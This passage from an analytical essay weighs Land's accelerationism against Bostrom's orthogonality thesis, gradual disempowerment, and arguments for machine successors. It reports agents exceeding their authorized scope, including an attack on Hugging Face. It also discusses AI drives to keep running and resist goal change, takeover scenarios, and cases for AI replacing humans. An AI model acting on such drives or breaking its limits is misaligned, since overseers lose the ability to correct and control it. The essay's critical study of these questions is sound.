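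Bostrom adds that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal. The sand-counting machine will count more sand if it keeps running, keeps counting sand as its goal, becomes more intelligent, and gets better technology and more resources. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro had described similar tendencies in 2008 as "basic AI drives".

Land thinks these drives are the only real purposes. In "Against Orthogonality", quoted in Malcolm Pollack's blog post *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), he writes, "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." He means that every final goal in nature is an overgrown means to some other goal. He considers intelligence itself the most important drive, and he expects an AI that can improve itself to pursue more intelligence and discard whatever purposes people gave it.

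Pollack finds the sentence about nature plausible. Evolution may have given people love, loyalty and a sense of justice only because these helped their ancestors pass on genes. But a value's origin doesn't determine what it is now. Adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes, and couples who use contraception aren't mistaken about what they want. So natural selection produced creatures that often ignore what it selected them for. This supports Land's view that an AI may not stay bound to its makers' goals, but it counts against his view of what the AI would pursue instead. When people turned to goals other than passing on their genes, they took up music, football and religion, and few made greater intelligence their main purpose.

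Land also adapts a thought experiment in a post called "Will-to-Think". Writers on AI often imagine offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, which he refuses because he doesn't want people to die. Land's pill would instead make Gandhi far more intelligent, but might alter his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land thinks that anyone who refuses this pill trusts something else more than intelligence, and that nobody can defend refusing it by reasoning without relying on the intelligence they refuse to trust.

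But people can have good reasons to refuse the pill. Suppose a mother learns that it carries a 10 per cent chance that she will stop caring about her children. She may refuse because her children need her. Greater intelligence would help her solve her problems only if she still wanted to solve them. Bostrom expects most intelligent agents to protect their final goals for this reason. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it.

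### Would competition change the goals?

Land's best argument is about competition. Suppose one AI system reinvests everything it earns and grows by 10 per cent a year, while another spends a tenth of its earnings on paperclips and grows by 9 per cent. If they start out equal, the first will be about 2.5 times as large after a century and 96 times as large after five centuries. The paperclip maker becomes unimportant without anyone having to persuade it that its goal is silly.

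But a patient paperclip maker could reinvest everything now and make its paperclips later. It would then grow by 10 per cent too, so competition would not favour either system. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay that defends Land's view, argues in reply that a goal like "make paperclips" takes extra work to keep. The machine must keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and it must resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival whose only goal is more intelligence avoids this work.

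Keeping a fixed goal, such as making paperclips, may put a machine at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage could be tiny, since a machine that can run a whole industry should easily be able to keep track of its goal. Competition might also favour something other than intelligence. One reader noted that ants do extremely well because they suit their surroundings, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might beat a few very clever ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with people to rule the world, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt. Nobody has shown which comparison fits AI better.

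The author concedes that a machine with a foolish goal might also defeat all its rivals, ending the competition before it had changed that goal, and calls this the real crux. The essay lists evidence that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models that keep their exact training goals even when their picture of the world changes greatly. Current models don't redesign themselves freely enough to test the argument fully.

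So Land shows that self-improvement is useful for many goals, which Bostrom had already said, and that competition might reward machines that value it for its own sake, but not that every intelligent machine must value it that way. Bostrom also thinks its usefulness has limits. Intelligence takes resources, and an agent that can get good advice may need less of its own. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

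Land and Bostrom are partly addressing different questions, because Land predicts which minds will win, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. The selection essay accepts even that. If intelligence can go with almost any goal, people could in principle build a superintelligence that cared about human welfare, but they could also fail and build one that didn't. Bostrom warns that the thesis doesn't make it easy to give a machine a goal that respects people. He thinks operators' control depends largely on engineering, but if Land is right, no engineering can preserve that control for long.

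### How well do operators control AI now?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Agents at leading AI laboratories acted outside their authorized scope, most notably when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. These incidents don't confirm Land's theory, because an agent can break its limits without pursuing more intelligence for its own sake. An agent rewarded in training for completing tasks may learn to get around whatever stands in its way, including its operators' rules. Bostrom's idea of instrumental goals explains such behavior at least as well as Land's theory does.

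These incidents also show that people can lose one kind of control while keeping the other. OpenAI's operators failed to keep some agents within their limits, but its managers could still stop training the company's models. They will keep that ability only while the systems that break their limits are too weak to prevent people from shutting them down.

There is some evidence that operators can improve their control. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which automated researchers, AI systems that do research, reduced all ten of the failures that the study targeted. One common fear is that AI will improve faster than people can learn to make it safe. If AI can do much of the safety research, that research might keep up. But a failure that has been reduced can still occur, and the study covered failures that someone had already identified. Operators who rely on automated researchers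 must also be able to tell whether the research is sound.

### Losing control to machines that obey

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society even if every AI system followed its instructions and none plotted to take power. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because of deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. But they think the more important reason, though less visible, is that all three need people in order to work.

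People do most of the work and buying in the economy. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. A shop sells good coffee because its customers have money, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work, the money would no longer go mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want.

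Competition would push companies to let AI make more decisions. A firm that insisted on a person approving every decision would lose to one that let AI make decisions faster. The change could begin before the AI was ready. If a hospital expects AI to read scans in ten years, it has less reason to train people to read them now, so it will depend on AI sooner.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first could lead to the second. Suppose an economy's output is 100, all of which goes to people. Output grows by 30 per cent a year for ten years, to about 1,379, while people's income only doubles, to 200. AI-run businesses keep the rest and reinvest it. People are twice as rich as before but now account for less than 15 per cent of spending.

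Suppose that people and AI-run businesses each spend a tenth of their income on land. The amount of land is fixed, so its price rises almost fourteenfold. People's share of the land falls from all of it to about 15 per cent, even though they spend twice as much on it as before. The same could happen with energy or anything else that people and machines both need and can't quickly produce more of.

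People would still legally own the businesses, so shareholders could prevent this by demanding the profits. But shareholders can enforce their rights only if a state protects them, and most people own few shares or none. The economic outcome therefore depends on what happens to the state.

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government funded by taxes has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which can often ignore its people. If machines also replaced police officers and soldiers, nobody would be left to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

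They make a similar argument about culture. Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them, which put some limit on how harmful they could be. A religion that required all its followers to starve themselves would soon have none. AI systems could keep such an idea going without human believers. A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts ended up in later models' training data, and some models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

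Using one of these systems to protect another can make things worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives every citizen an income. This solves the immediate problem of poverty, but citizens then depend on the government for their living, and it no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think such effects would reinforce one another and that the result could be permanent.

### The same premises, the opposite conclusion

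An accelerationist could have written much of this. Kulveit and colleagues believe that competition rewards those who hand over more to machines: "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." Land's picture of mankind as a temporary host fits their account of the economy fairly well, but he welcomes the process that they call an existential catastrophe.

"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes that researchers measure how much influence people still have, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. It also calls for societies to limit the influence of AI and strengthen human control over institutions. But according to the paper, nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the loss of human influence. The paper therefore treats people's weak control over AI's course as a reason to strengthen that control.

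The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a healthy democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Retired people in rich countries do little paid work but have a lot of political influence because they vote. These cases are only limited evidence that people can keep power without working, since pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and most Norwegians of working age have jobs. No country has tested whether voting alone would protect a population whose work nobody needed.

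The scenario also requires machines to replace almost everyone. If AI did 90 per cent of today's work but people still did the rest, and that work was essential, they could still strike. Their bargaining power would depend on how easily employers could replace them.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, also objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment are still technologically determinist. In his view, they extend present trends while assuming that people's attitudes will stay much the same, and they include only feedback that makes the danger worse. He expects people to form movements, fight over AI and change course, as they have with earlier technologies.

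Jedlička also points out that people react to what they expect, even if it hasn't happened. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sharp break in society caused by the expectation of extremely powerful AI. Such a political upheaval could come before the technology.

His objection is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues. They ask whether people would notice the process and stop it, and answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. They also think a state with advanced AI might prevent protests before they became effective. But they mostly describe how resistance would weaken, and Jedlička is right that it could first grow stronger. American campaigns against data centres have already stopped some of them. If both sides are right, people can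 resist most effectively while governments still need them as workers and taxpayers.

### Will competition keep AI friendly, and conscious?

Effective accelerationists also think competition is powerful, but they expect it to protect people. They argue that if many companies and individuals run AI systems, no single system can dominate, and useful systems will drive out harmful ones. Using many systems does have advantages. A society that relied on one AI would have no backup if it failed, and people can use one system to detect another's mistakes or defend against its attacks.

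The evidence for this is strongest where customers can see the harm and go elsewhere, as with OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o. It is much weaker where buyers don't notice the harm or someone else suffers it. Cigarette makers competed for decades without making cigarettes safe. Competition among AI systems would reward whatever their buyers paid for, which could include manipulating voters or breaking into a rival's computers. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, more and more of the buyers would be AI systems.

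Having many AI systems doesn't guarantee that they will restrain one another. The attack on Hugging Face involved many agents, and the presence of the others didn't prevent it. But those agents all came from one company, so the attack provides little evidence about what independent rivals would do. Nobody has tested whether competition among very capable systems would keep them beneficial.

In their *Notes*, Verdon and Bayeslord also address the fear that intelligent machines might be "zombies", which behave cleverly but feel nothing. They reply that such machines would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones, so there is no need to worry about creating them. Their thermodynamics doesn't support this, because no known law of physics makes a conscious system better at using energy than an unconscious one that does the same things.

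The evolutionary half of the argument is a little better. Many animals seem to be conscious, so consciousness may have helped their ancestors survive. But it might have helped only because brains work in a particular way, or it might be a side effect of something else that was useful. Machines could solve the same problems differently. Chess programs can beat any human player, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so nobody could currently check whether conscious AI systems were outcompeting unconscious ones.

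If the *Notes* are wrong about this, competition could produce a society full of technological wonders with nobody left to benefit from them. Bostrom described this possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calling it "a Disneyland without children".

### Would machine successors be a good outcome?

Some people would welcome a future in which machines replaced humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children, and called his 1988 book about them *Mind Children*. Parents usually hope their children will achieve more than they did, and he thought people could feel the same about machines.

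The philosopher Derek Shiller makes a more careful argument in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017). In his view, people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if they can do so without sacrificing much. It may become possible to create artificial beings whose lives would be much better than human ones. If it does, Shiller concludes, people should arrange for their own species to die out so that these beings can have the planet's resources. People could do this without killing anyone, by no longer having children.

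Shiller's argument is valuable because it specifies that the successors must be conscious and that their lives must go well. It therefore gives no reason to welcome the replacement of people by a machine merely because the machine is more powerful. Nor does it support Land's preference for greater intelligence regardless of its goals or whether it feels anything.

People who care about the quality of future lives can still reject Shiller's conclusion. Many people's lives center on things that would end with humanity, such as their families, languages and religions, and they may reasonably consider that a large loss. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams imagined fair-minded, well-informed aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without human beings. He thought a person could reasonably take the human side without first finding a flaw in the aliens' calculation.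 Others reply that loyalty to one's species is no better than loyalty to one's race, but racism involves denying people an equal place in a world they share. Someone who wants humanity to continue need not deny anything to a conscious machine that already exists.

Another objection is that good things depend on very particular values, and that machines without those values would fill the universe with things nobody has reason to care about. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* takes this objection more seriously than any other, and replies that understanding, beauty and agency might not need human brains, even if human brains happen to value them. That is possible, but it gives no reason to expect that the machines that win a competition would care about beauty.

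Neither of accelerationism's main claims helps settle this dispute, because both are descriptive and the dispute is about values. AI prevailing over humans wouldn't settle it either. Rats that arrived on ships have wiped out many species of island birds, and few people think the islands are better for it. Pollack uses this point against Land. If nature contains no higher purpose, it gives no one a reason to prefer intelligence, and people are free to side with "the monkeys", his and Land's word for human beings and their concerns.

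How machines came to replace people would also matter. Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, opposes a violent takeover by AI but thinks a peaceful one would probably be good, or at least neutral. In the peaceful takeover he describes, AI systems gain legal rights and acquire power through trade and voluntary agreements, while people live well on investments, welfare and the few jobs in which customers prefer a human. This would be better than a violent takeover. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, everyone could agree to each step without agreeing to the result. A manager might hand each decision to a machine only because her firm would fail otherwise, and a voter might accept each change because his country would otherwise fall behind.
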